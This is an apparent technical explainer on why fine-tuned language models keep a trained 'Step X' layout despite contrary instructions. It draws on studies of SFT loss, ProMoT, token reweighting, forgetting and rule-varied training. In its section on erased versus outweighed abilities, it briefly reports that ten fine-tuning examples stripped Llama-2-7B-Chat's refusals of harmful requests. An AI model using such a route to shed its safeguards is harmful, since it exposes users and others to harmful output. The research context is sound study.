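# Why models fine-tuned on step-by-step reasoning keep its layout when told to write otherwise

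## What format overfitting is and how step-by-step training data invites it

Format overfitting is the tendency of a language model fine-tuned on examples that share one layout to use that layout even when a user asks for another. For example, a model might be fine-tuned on several thousand solved arithmetic problems, with every solution split into paragraphs headed "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. If a user then gives it a word problem and asks for a single-sentence answer without numbered steps, the model could reach the correct answer but still write four numbered paragraphs.

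Some models use this layout by default. One is a version of the open model Mistral 7B fine-tuned on MetaMATH, a collection of mathematical problems with solutions. Its model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, gives an example in which the input is a problem about duck eggs with no further instructions. The output runs from "Step 1:" to "Step 4:", and a special tag closes each step. This layout lets a program find each step in order to score it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, built a verifier that scores each step of a solution separately. The card doesn't show what the model does when a user objects to the layout, and much of the published evidence on that question concerns formats other than "Step X".

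### From next-token prediction to imitation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it learns next-token prediction: given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its parameters so that the token that did come next becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has had no training in answering requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this kind of learning on a curated set of prompts paired with example responses, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out. The loss is the quantity that training drives down. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, define it as an average over the dataset $D$, which in slightly simplified notation reads

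$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gives probability 0.25 adds about 1.39 to the loss; one with probability 0.99 adds 0.01.

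The loss rewards high probability on the exact tokens of the example response. Correctness matters only because the example happens to be correct. A different response that reaches the same answer without headings gets no credit, and any probability the model gives it is taken from the example. The standard loss also weights all tokens equally, so the word "Step" and the colon after the numeral count as much as any digit of the result. Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) criticize this equal weighting in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, because a short final answer then counts for little beside a long stretch of reasoning. Many developers compute the loss on the response tokens alone, as *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) does. The prompt then influences the model's predictions, but the model isn't trained to reproduce it.

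Chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning written out in steps before an answer. In the duck-egg example, it is part of the text the user reads. Newer reasoning models first write a reasoning trace, then a separate final response addressed to the user. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) defines the trace as the tokens between the markers that open and close the model's thinking. A request for one sentence normally applies to the final response, so a model can follow it there while its trace keeps every numbered heading.

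In distillation, a student model is trained on example responses from another model, called the teacher.

### Format, and overfitting to it

Format here means the features of a text that stay the same across examples whatever the problem, such as headings, numbering, length, language, punctuation and fixed phrases. Even a single word can be part of the format. The teacher model's prompt in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) specifies reasoning that starts with "Okay, ", so the student is trained on trace after trace with the same opening. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a case involving length, in which a model was trained on letter puzzles that apply a transformation twice. When a puzzle called for only one application, the model padded its reasoning to the two-step length.

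Format is hard to separate from broader writing style. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that student models reproduce their teacher's typical sentence patterns even after visible markers such as thinking tags are removed. Deleting the "Step X" headings from a dataset might therefore leave much of the teacher's style in place.

Format overfitting means that a model reproduces the format of its training examples despite a contrary instruction, which is a user's request for a different format. This stretches the textbook sense of "overfitting", in which loss keeps falling on the training data while it rises on held-out data of the same kind. A model that has learned "Step 1:" perfectly will do well on held-out solutions that also begin with "Step 1:", so an ordinary validation set won't reveal the problem. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting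 in SFT* (2025) distinguishes textbook overfitting from format specialization, its name for a model's narrow adaptation to the format of its fine-tuning task. The paper adds that format specialization often appears early and may leave deeper knowledge undamaged.

Three other conditions can produce the same unwanted headings. One is a default layout, which every model has for when nobody specifies a format. A default is harmless if the model drops it when asked, but some models don't. *Pixtral 12B* (2024), which introduces an open model for text and images, gave several competing models an explicit answer format and found that the Llama-3.2 family kept to its own. Those models wrote "Answer:" in bold and left out the "Final" that the prompt asked for. That looks like format overfitting, though the comparison did not trace the behaviour to particular training data. In practice, a default and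 overfitting differ in how often the model ignores the requested format, so a single such output proves little.

A model may also have lost the ability to write in other formats. One can check by giving it the first few words of an unnumbered sentence to finish, or by asking it for prose on another subject. If it can do either, it still has the ability, and the headings reflect what it tends to write after a mathematical problem. Usage varies, and *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* classes format specialization itself as a form of forgetting.

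Finally, the model may not have understood the instruction. Testing the same instruction on the model before fine-tuning helps to rule this out, as does scoring task competence separately from instruction adherence, as Lin and colleagues do. The letter-puzzle model's output alone does not show whether it understood the request for one step and padded its answer anyway, or never understood the request. Instruction following in general means doing what the prompt asks, and researchers usually score it with constraints that a program can check, such as "no commas", as in the widely used IFEval test.

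### How a dataset comes to have one layout

Writing worked solutions by hand costs far more than labelling answers, so a large body of research generates the reasoning automatically, according to the survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025). Researchers usually send questions with known answers to one teacher model under one fixed prompt and keep only the responses that pass a check, a method called rejection sampling. *HEAL* (2026) formalizes this method and notes that the resulting loss compels the student to mimic the teacher's steps as well as its answers.

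Several papers follow this recipe. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, had the model DeepSeekMath write step-by-step solutions and kept the 374,000 with correct final answers. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) prints a single generation prompt for a multiple-choice test and keeps 15,000 responses with correct answers. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 responses per question from one specialised model and discarded the incorrect ones.

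None of these stages makes the format more varied. Solutions from a single teacher reflect its habits, and a fixed prompt removes variation the teacher might otherwise have shown. The check on the final answer accepts correct solutions with or without headings, so it cannot restore the lost variety. It may narrow the format further, because a program that searches for a fixed closing phrase will reject correct solutions that end differently.

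A generation prompt can prescribe the layout tightly. *How Hard Does It Think?* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to start directly with "Step 1:", begin every step with "Step X:" on a new line, keep each step to a single line, close with "The final answer is:" and write nothing after that. A pattern-matching rule then splits the text at the headers. If an output lacks a readable closing phrase, the program tries again, up to five times. For one of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, the prompt also includes a worked example to improve compliance. Wei and colleagues used the headers to measure how much internal processing a model devotes to each step, and they did not fine-tune any model on the outputs. A fine-tuning dataset built from such outputs would have the property that the duck-egg example assumes.

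Lai and colleagues came closer to that. To collect mistakes, they began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", which made it continue in numbered steps, and they then used those steps in training. But they used preference training, in which a model learns to favour a correct step over a wrong one, rather than SFT.

Some prompts make the layout conditional. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reprints the system prompt from the official evaluation of Llama 3, which calls for "## Step 1:" headings on problems of three steps or more and a concise solution on simpler ones. Data generated this way would show a student model that not every solution has headings, but it would contain no examples of a user asking for a different layout.

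### When the request disappears before training

The generation prompt is written for the teacher, so the developer has to decide what prompt the student will see in training. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of distillation in which the training input includes the template that queried the teacher, so the student sees the request for a format together with the format. Other developers leave the request out of the training input.

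Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the products of chemical reactions, and they print both the teacher's and the student's prompts in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*. Their prompt for the teacher, Kimi K3, asked for an explanation of 150 to 300 words under five numbered headings, from "Reaction type" to "Retrosynthetic note". They then placed the teacher's text in the reasoning trace of 40,000 training examples, under a shorter prompt that gives the starting molecules and asks only for an answer between tags. The student's data therefore contains the headings without the instruction that produced them, so they appear only as the text that follows a reaction.

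The student picked up the style of these texts. Aneesh and colleagues counted phrases that signal second thoughts, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Before training, Qwen3-8B, the smaller of their two starting models, used them in every trace. They appeared in 11% of the teacher's texts and, after SFT, in 13% of the student's traces. The phrases may have become rare because the teacher was asked for short, fixed-format texts, or because it could see the correct product while writing; the experiment does not separate these explanations. The student still responded somewhat to instructions. Asked to think more, it wrote 651 tokens of reasoning on average, against 488 with no added instruction and 451 when told to commit to its first well-supported conclusion. None of the added instructions asked it to drop the headings, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that the student inherited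 a style than that it resists instructions to change it.

The missing request matters because the SFT loss may not distinguish a student that always writes headings from one that writes them unless the user objects. If no user in the dataset objects, the two can assign the same probability to every token, which gives them the same loss. The loss then gives training no reason to favor the second student. Keeping the generation prompt in the data only partly fixes this, because a request that never changes gives the student no practice in following a different one. However, the student can learn to associate headings with that prompt, which a user can later leave out.

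### Consequences for programs, users and evaluations

Developers often want a fixed format. The medical question-answering project mentioned above used SFT as a "format warm start" because the base model did not reliably write the tags that a program needed to find its answers. The same reliability becomes a fault when the model is used with another program that requires a bare number. A person who wanted one sentence gets four paragraphs, waits longer for them, and pays more if the service charges by the token.

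The damage to evaluations is harder to see, because a score can change with the format while the underlying skill stays the same. When the Pixtral developers changed their prompt to request the answer format that Llama-3.2 already tended to use, the 11-billion-parameter Llama's exact-match scores rose by more than 15 points on both MathVista and MMMU, two tests of reasoning about images. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a faulty parser extracted category names that a model had mentioned only in passing. Correcting the parser raised the model's measured accuracy at sorting news articles from 27% to 86%.

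Training can produce the same illusion. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) reports that a Qwen model often finished its solution and then began writing a new user's turn, which broke the scoring program and made the score collapse. After reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of example responses, the model kept to the template. Part of any gain measured across that training would therefore come from better layout. Scoring that depends on format can also hide a gain. *ALERT* (2022) found that a fine-tuned version of the language model OPT outperformed the original once that dependence was removed.

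Shi and colleagues explicitly include format in their score, with a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on adherence to the expected structure. For Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary SFT gave 83.8% correct answers, and SFT with tags around the reasoning and the answer gave 83.0%. But the model trained with tags had the higher combined score, 0.881 against 0.822, because it almost always produced the expected structure.

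## Why training learns the layout before the content

The SFT loss weights all tokens equally, but a model learns some sooner than others. A model fine-tuned on solutions with "Step X" headings tends to write the headings reliably long before its arithmetic improves much. The difference comes from how training combines many examples into a single update.

### Shared tokens and problem-specific tokens

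Let $F$ be the positions in a response whose tokens recur in every example, such as headings, colons and the closing phrase. Let $C$ be the positions whose tokens depend on the problem. The loss on one response is then a sum of two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t\in F} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t\in C} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Nothing in this formula favours $F$. But training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, and it first averages that gradient over a batch of examples. One can write the gradient from example $i$ as $s + r_i$, where $s$ is common to all examples and $r_i$ belongs to that problem alone. Over a batch of $n$ examples the average is

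$$\bar g = s + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

Every example pushes the model towards "Step", so averaging does not shrink $s$. The $r_i$ point in different directions and partly cancel. If they are unrelated, the size of their average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a batch of 64 it is about an eighth the size of a typical $r_i$. The contrast is smaller in real datasets because solved problems also share some content, such as the rules of multiplication.

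Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this kind of reinforcement as a general explanation of why neural networks generalize from real data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) tested the idea on photographs. The examples a network learned early had more in common with one another than the hard ones did, and the network learned them faster only when enough of them were present together. An identical heading in every example is an extreme case of this similarity.

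The pull towards a shared token also fades as the model learns it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct token, which is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. The strength of the pull is therefore 0.73 at $p = 0.27$ but only 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. So the headings dominate the early updates, and the later updates come mostly from the content.

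A token the model has mastered contributes hardly any gradient, so frequent, easy tokens could crowd out the others only early in training or through sheer numbers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) therefore seems to overstate its case. It argues that these tokens use up the training effort before the model learns the rare tokens that decide an answer, an effect it calls gradient starvation.

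*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured the loss on each token in long reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-R1. About 55% of the tokens had a loss below 0.1 (a probability above 90%) before SFT, and about 75% did afterwards. The most frequent high-loss tokens were words such as "Perhaps" and "Another", which open a new line of thought. In traces from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, they were words like "Thus" and "yields". A current model therefore has little to learn about most tokens in its training data, and some of the remaining training signal comes from the teacher's habitual connectives.

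### A model that answered "True" to trivia questions

The fullest demonstration that models learn format first is *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022). Wang, Si and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset of "True" or "False" questions about whether one piece of text entails another. During training, they tested the model on unrelated tasks, with one solved example of the new task in each prompt.

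After 300 steps of fine-tuning on RTE, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs on an English-to-German translation prompt were also "True" or "False". Asked for a one-sentence summary of a news story about a Grand Prix, the model wrote "True". RTE has only 2,490 training examples and each step used 64, so 300 steps were nearly eight passes through the data.

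To find out when the model learned the format, Wang and colleagues made a copy of RTE with shuffled labels. The answers were still "True" and "False" but were unrelated to the texts, so a model could learn little from the copy except the format. They used the gradient on this copy to represent format learning alone, and measured the cosine of the angle between it and the ordinary gradient on the same inputs. The cosine is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. It fell from close to 1 at step 0 to about 0.2 at step 400, when nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False".

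The cosine compares only directions, so it doesn't measure how much of the model's total change went into format. RTE is also an extreme case because its format allows only two outputs, whereas "Step X" headings take up a small part of a long solution. And the test prompts showed a different format by example but didn't explicitly request it. Still, the effect also appeared in answers longer than one word. In a second run, the team fine-tuned mT5 to translate English into French, a task where the output language is part of the format. When then given a sentence to translate into German, the model answered in French.

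The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a later case that is closer to step-by-step reasoning. The developers ran SFT on long reasoning traces for about 16,000 steps to train Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters. They report that the model began to use the markers around its thinking very early, while its reasoning kept improving throughout. They saw the early markers in manual checks and give no count, but the gradient argument predicts this order.

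### Moving the format into a removable prompt

If the model learns the format first, a developer can have something outside the model learn it instead. Wang and colleagues based their method, ProMoT ("prompt tuning with model tuning"), on this idea.

The first stage freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, which is a set of extra vectors, here usually 100, placed before every input. A model converts the words of an ordinary prompt into vectors, but training can adjust the soft prompt's vectors freely, and they need not match any words. Because the soft prompt is small, it should pick up the format easily and the harder content less well.

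In the second stage, the soft prompt stays attached but frozen, and training changes the model itself. The prompt already makes "True" and "False" very probable, so $p-1$ is close to zero for the format and most of the remaining gradient comes from the content. After training, the developer keeps the prompt for inputs that need the trained format and removes it for all others.

The table shows results for mT5 after training on RTE. For the last four rows, each test prompt included one solved example, and ProMoT ran without its soft prompt.

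| Test | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 47.65 | 92.06 | 92.78 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 17.58 | 0.15 | 17.64 |
| English to German (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 3.97 | 0.00 | 2.02 |
| XSum summaries (ROUGE-2, overlap with a reference summary) | 6.41 | 0.00 | 7.02 |
| Average over eight other tasks | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 |

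The average understates the damage from standard fine-tuning. Six of the eight scores fell to almost nothing, but a seventh rose from 46 to 73, on a task that also has "True" and "False" among its answers. ProMoT avoided most of the loss but not all of it, as the German translations show. On PaLM 8B, which generates text the way most current models do, training on French translation lowered the average from 26.09 to 17.80 with the standard method and to 22.37 with ProMoT.

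The benefit depends on training the prompt first. When Wang and colleagues trained the prompt and model together, the score on TriviaQA dropped to 0.75. The score was 0.83 with a frozen prompt of random vectors, and 0.03 with a solved example in ordinary words before each training input.

ProMoT needs more training than standard fine-tuning. The team allowed 5,000 steps for the prompt and 1,000 for the model, compared with 1,000 for standard fine-tuning, and each prompt step still has to run the entire model. Every experiment finished within a day on 64 Google TPUs. The team also warns that they can't guarantee how much of the format the prompt will absorb, and they tested no model above 15 billion parameters.

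None of these experiments used worked solutions. To apply the method to "Step X" headings, a developer would train the soft prompt and then the model on worked solutions, and detach the prompt when a user objects to headings. The system would have to recognise the objection, and the mathematical skill would have to work without the prompt used in training. The translation results are encouraging on the second requirement. After ProMoT training on French, mT5 without its soft prompt scored 15.52 on translation into German, up from 3.97, and 18.54 into Romanian, up from 1.82.

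### Separating boilerplate from reasoning

Another approach keeps the format in the model but changes how much each token counts. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses records of models that use software tools. In many of these records, each response has fields labelled "Thought", "Action" and "Action Input". Boilerplate tokens include these labels and stock phrases such as "Based on the user's request". Reasoning tokens carry what is specific to the request.

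To tell them apart, Ye and colleagues extended the shuffling idea to whole responses. They took 1% of the data, reassigned the responses to the wrong requests and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the result. The copy can still learn that "Thought:" comes first, but it can't learn which tool suits which request. For each token $y_k$ in the real data they then computed

$$LD(y_k) = \ell_{\text{shuffled}}(y_k) - \ell_{\text{original}}(y_k),$$

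the loss under the copy minus the loss under the original model. If the difference is zero or negative, the token counts as boilerplate, and otherwise as reasoning. In a request about smartphones, the test marked "I should call" as boilerplate and the "smart_phones" part of a tool's name as reasoning. On tokens whose role is beyond doubt, such as brackets and field labels, it was wrong 0.82% of the time in one dataset and 2.62% in the other. It would work less well on data whose stock phrases vary a lot.

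Their training method then weights the two groups by their losses $L_b$ (boilerplate) and $L_r$ (reasoning):

$$\omega_r = \frac{e^{L_r/\tau}}{e^{L_b/\tau}+e^{L_r/\tau}}, \qquad \omega_b = 1-\omega_r .$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in loss. With $\tau = 1$ and losses of 2 for reasoning and 1 for boilerplate, reasoning gets a weight of 0.73. Since boilerplate is easier to predict, reasoning usually gets the larger weight. On four tool-use tests, the method raised the average score of Llama-3-8B from 52.5 to 59.3 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 55.4 to 60.0. The largest gain came on Nexus, a test unlike the training data, where Llama-3-8B went from 14.0 to 27.8. When format tokens were identified by hand-written patterns, which miss the stock phrases, the averages fell below those of plain SFT.

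The Nexus prompt also goes against the trained layout by telling the model to return only a function call, so that a program can run it directly. In the three examples that Ye and colleagues print, the plain SFT model writes a label, then the call, then a paragraph headed "Explanation", while the model trained with the new weights writes only the call. The plain SFT model's extra text is format overfitting in the sense used here, and some of the gain on Nexus may come from cleaner output. But the three examples were chosen, so they don't show how often either model follows the instruction.

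Puzzlingly, training with the new weights left the loss on boilerplate tokens about as low as plain SFT did, so the model still learned the layout. The log-odds example below suggests a possible explanation, which is that two models with almost the same loss on a heading can differ greatly in how readily they drop it.

Later reweighting methods differ in which tokens they favour. As Li and colleagues describe them, DFT weights each token by the probability the model already gives it, and ProFit leaves out tokens with low probability. Both continue to reinforce tokens the model already finds likely, including headings. In *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the standard loss makes the model too certain of tokens it has mastered and puts too much pressure on very uncertain ones. Their method, TrimSFT, reduces the weight at both extremes and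 beat plain SFT by up to 26.9 points on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Of these methods, TrimSFT seems the most likely to reduce the weight on headings, but Jia and colleagues evaluated it on mathematical accuracy. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that probability or loss alone barely separates a hard reasoning step from a noisy token.

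Li and colleagues point out that such weights, being zero or more, can weaken or strengthen the push towards an example token but can't reverse it. Their own method, SCALE, adjusts the learned change after training and can reverse it. But SCALE picks the adjustment that makes the model's predictions more certain, and a model that always writes headings already predicts them with high certainty.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

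Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps them fixed and trains only pairs of much smaller matrices, whose products are added to selected weight matrices. The evidence suggests that even this small change affects the model's own style.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, had a fine-tuned model write a response and then checked how the original model would have ranked each token. They called a token shifted if it was outside the original model's top three. With LoRA, few tokens shifted, and those were mainly stylistic or opening words, such as "typically" and "However". The difference between the two models was largest in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. Full fine-tuning shifted tokens of every kind throughout the sentence. About 81% of the words that began with a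 shifted token also occurred in the training data.

So a LoRA model copies less from its training data, but what it copies is mostly style. A "Step 1:" heading comes at the start of a sentence, where LoRA had its greatest effect, so LoRA may not keep a model from learning such headings. However, Ghosh and colleagues studied general instruction data, and they say datasets for imitating step-by-step reasoning in mathematics may behave differently.

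### How a small loss can hide a strong habit

Training can make a heading likely even when the prompt asks for another format, as an example with invented numbers shows. Assume that influences on a token add up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Before training, the log-odds of "Step" as the first token are −1, a probability of 27%. A request for a single sentence lowers them by 5 to −6, or 0.2%. Training on solutions with headings then adds 8 whatever the prompt, which raises the log-odds to 2, or 88%, despite the request.

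| | Log-odds without the instruction | Probability | Log-odds with the instruction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1 | 27% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Halfway (+4) | 3 | 95% | −2 | 12% |
| After training (+8) | 7 | 99.9% | 2 | 88% |

The loss on that token, measured on training examples that contain no such instruction, falls from 1.31 to 0.05 in the first half and to 0.001 in the second. A developer watching the loss curve would see almost no change in the second half, yet the chance of an unwanted heading rises from 12% to 88%. Making a model more certain than the task requires, which TrimSFT tries to limit, may therefore affect how well it follows contrary instructions more than it affects accuracy.

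This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that training adds 8 everywhere. A model could also learn to add 8 only when the prompt has no instruction against the layout, and if the training data included varied instructions, that would give a lower loss than adding 8 everywhere.

### Whether the ability is erased or outweighed

In the example, the instruction lowers the log-odds by 5 both before and after training, but after training the habit outweighs it. If training had erased the model's response to the instruction, the probability would be 99.9% with or without the instruction. The difference matters because a developer can restore an outweighed ability with a modest correction but would have to teach an erased one again.

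Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models still follow instructions when a task is reworded, but they can do much worse when the kind of output changes. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned two models on single tasks, then tested them with prompts in the training format and with plain instructions for the same task and kind of output. Llama-3-8B did about equally well with both. Training on classification, however, lowered text-generation scores by 61.4% on average, while training on text generation had almost no effect on classification scores. *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector* (2024) found that models tend to lose instruction following during tuning before they lose world knowledge.

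Kotha and colleagues offered an explanation that fits both findings, the task inference hypothesis: a fine-tuned model can still do the old task but takes its prompt for a request to do the new one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite their work for the finding that a different prompt can bring a lost ability back. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, put a similar idea into a formula, here slightly simplified:

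$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid \theta, x)\, P(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a task, not the parameters as in the loss above. $P(\theta \mid x)$ is how strongly the prompt $x$ calls up that task, and $P(y \mid \theta, x)$ is how the model carries it out. For a model with the "Step X" habit, one task would be "write a numbered solution" and another would be "answer in one sentence". On this account, fine-tuning mostly changes which task the prompt calls up.

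Jiang and colleagues tested it on four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each task they computed a function vector, which summarizes the activity of the ten attention heads that matter most for that task. When they added the original vector for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, to a fine-tuned model, its score rose by 7.3 points on average. In another case they subtracted the vector of the most recently trained task, and the score rose from 39.5 to 49.1. Such recoveries would be hard to explain if training had erased the ability, but they were only partial, and the results are from the best of the five layers they tried.

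Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, found an even larger gap between what a model shows and what it retains. They taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. Brief retraining on half of the old questions brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100%, or to 96% when done at the end of the second training. The retraining data did not include that other half, so the model must have retained the facts.

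The same pattern appeared when training targeted a habit instead of facts. Ten training examples were enough to make Llama-2-7B-Chat stop refusing harmful requests, and ten examples of refusals raised its safety score from 0% to about 99%. A layout is more like a habit of refusing than a fact such as someone's birthday, so this result is more relevant to headings.

Newer reasoning models show a similar pattern when fine-tuning removes a format instead of imposing one. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* fine-tuned models on examples without reasoning and varied only how the data represented the missing reasoning. When the examples left out the reasoning block, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions. When the examples contained an empty block, the model kept valid traces in 71% of outputs. Empty blocks did not always preserve the traces. Qwen3-8B,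 trained with them, produced valid traces on only 60% of GSM8K problems. Its overall accuracy fell to 80%, but its accuracy on answers that came with valid reasoning was 98%. This suggests the model could still reason but did so less often, unless the problems on which it kept its trace were also easier.

Palit and colleagues add a reason to expect both outweighing and erasure, at different speeds. When a model learns new facts, the part of the error common to those facts shifts the internal representations of all old facts together, while the part specific to each fact acts more slowly. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, recall of old facts collapsed before the model could recall almost any new ones. When the team subtracted the strongest single direction from each weight update, the model could again recall most of the old facts, whereas subtracting a random direction of the same size had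 no effect. Removing the strongest direction did not stop a slower loss of old facts, which differed from fact to fact.

The collapse reversed by itself when the new facts were arbitrary, such as random employers for invented people. Once the model had learned these facts one by one, the shared shift was no longer useful, and further training removed it. The shift stayed when the facts had something in common that helped to predict the answers, as the type of a product hints at its maker. A heading that opens every solution can always be predicted from what the examples share. If this explanation also applies to format, more training on the same solutions would keep the habit in place, while the slower erosion continued underneath it.

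## Why a changed instruction is ignored when training instructions never varied

If no training prompt includes an instruction to avoid headings, the SFT loss is the same for a model that always writes them and one that would drop them on request. More generally, if every example carries the same instruction, the model can minimize the loss without using it.

Lin and colleagues call their version of this idea the frozen-prompt hypothesis. They propose that a model learns to turn the varying parts of the prompt into a solution and to ignore the fixed parts. If a fixed part later changes, the model still responds as it did in training.

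### Two games with new rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues reported in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) that models trained with SFT often fail when the instructions change, while reinforcement learning makes models more robust. Lin and colleagues repeated the SFT part to find out why these failures happen. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two games.

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. The training prompt names four moves, "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right", and the data consist of 3,981 positions on a small grid with a single box, each with the correct next move. The test prompts rename the moves to letters, numbers or an arbitrary mixture in which "*" means up and "M" means right. In General Points, the player combines the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but in the test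 prompts they count as 5 or as 7.

Under the new rules, accuracy typically rose briefly and then collapsed to almost zero. Only Qwen on General Points kept some accuracy.

An accuracy of zero could mean that the model plays badly or that it ignores the new rules, so Lin and colleagues also measured validity. A Sokoban response is valid if it uses one of the names the prompt allows, even if the move is poor. A General Points response is valid if it gives the face cards their new value and forms a legal equation. Validity was high at the start of training and then fell quickly, again except with Qwen on General Points. So the models could follow the new rules before fine-tuning and stopped doing so during it.

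Low validity does not show what the models do instead, so the team built what they call fake environments, in which the prompt states the new rules but the scoring program applies the old ones. If the prompt says that "1" means up, the program accepts only "Up", so a model that obeys the prompt fails every time.

| Model and game | Old rules throughout | New rules throughout | New rules in the prompt, old rules in the scoring |
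|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Llama, Sokoban | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, General Points | 71% | 0% | 68% |
| Qwen, General Points | 61% | 23–25% | 1% |

To succeed at Sokoban, a model has to get the box onto its target within 30 moves. Qwen did this 93% of the time, which it could hardly have done if it were confused. It must have examined the grid and found good moves, then written their old names even though the prompt had given it new ones.

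The last row of the table doesn't fit this explanation. Qwen almost never succeeded at General Points by using the old card values, so sticking to them can't explain most of its failures under the new ones. The choice of checkpoint may partly explain this. For each model, Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over their other tests, and Qwen's could be from before it formed the habit.

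### Prompts that declare their own rules

Lin and colleagues' remedy was to vary the rules during training. For each Sokoban example, they named the four moves with random words and stated in the prompt which word meant which direction. A model can't predict these names from earlier examples, so it can lower the loss only by taking them from the prompt. For General Points, they trained on several sets of card values and stated in each prompt which set applied.

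The next table gives success rates on Sokoban, with Qwen first and Llama second. In the rows with CoT, the training examples contain written reasoning before the move. The last row is for reinforcement learning after ten steps of SFT.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | New names in the prompt, old names in the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98 / 92% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 93 / 90% |
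| Moves only, varied names | 91 / 91% | 92 / 89% | 89 / 91% | 84 / 85% | 0 / 0% |
| CoT, fixed names | 100 / 99% | 73 / 32% | 80 / 43% | 22 / 21% | 3 / 32% |
| CoT, varied names | 100 / 99% | 97 / 95% | 98 / 95% | 100 / 99% | 0 / 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 / 43% | 76 / 18% | 69 / 28% | 55 / 10% | 0 / 0% |

Varying the names raised the models' success rates from zero to at least 84%. The models trained on words but also did well with letters, numbers and symbols, which suggests that they had learned to look the names up. On General Points, the same approach raised Llama's accuracy from 0% to 64% and Qwen's from 23% to 71% when face cards counted as 5. It helped little when face cards counted as 12, and both models stayed at or below 10%. That variant also requires arithmetic with larger numbers than the training data contained, and CoT raised accuracy on it to 85% and 83%.

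CoT made the models less rigid even when the names never changed in training. One possible reason is that a model can restate the rules in its written reasoning before applying them, which makes the final move depend more on the prompt. But Llama still solved 32% of the puzzles by the old names.

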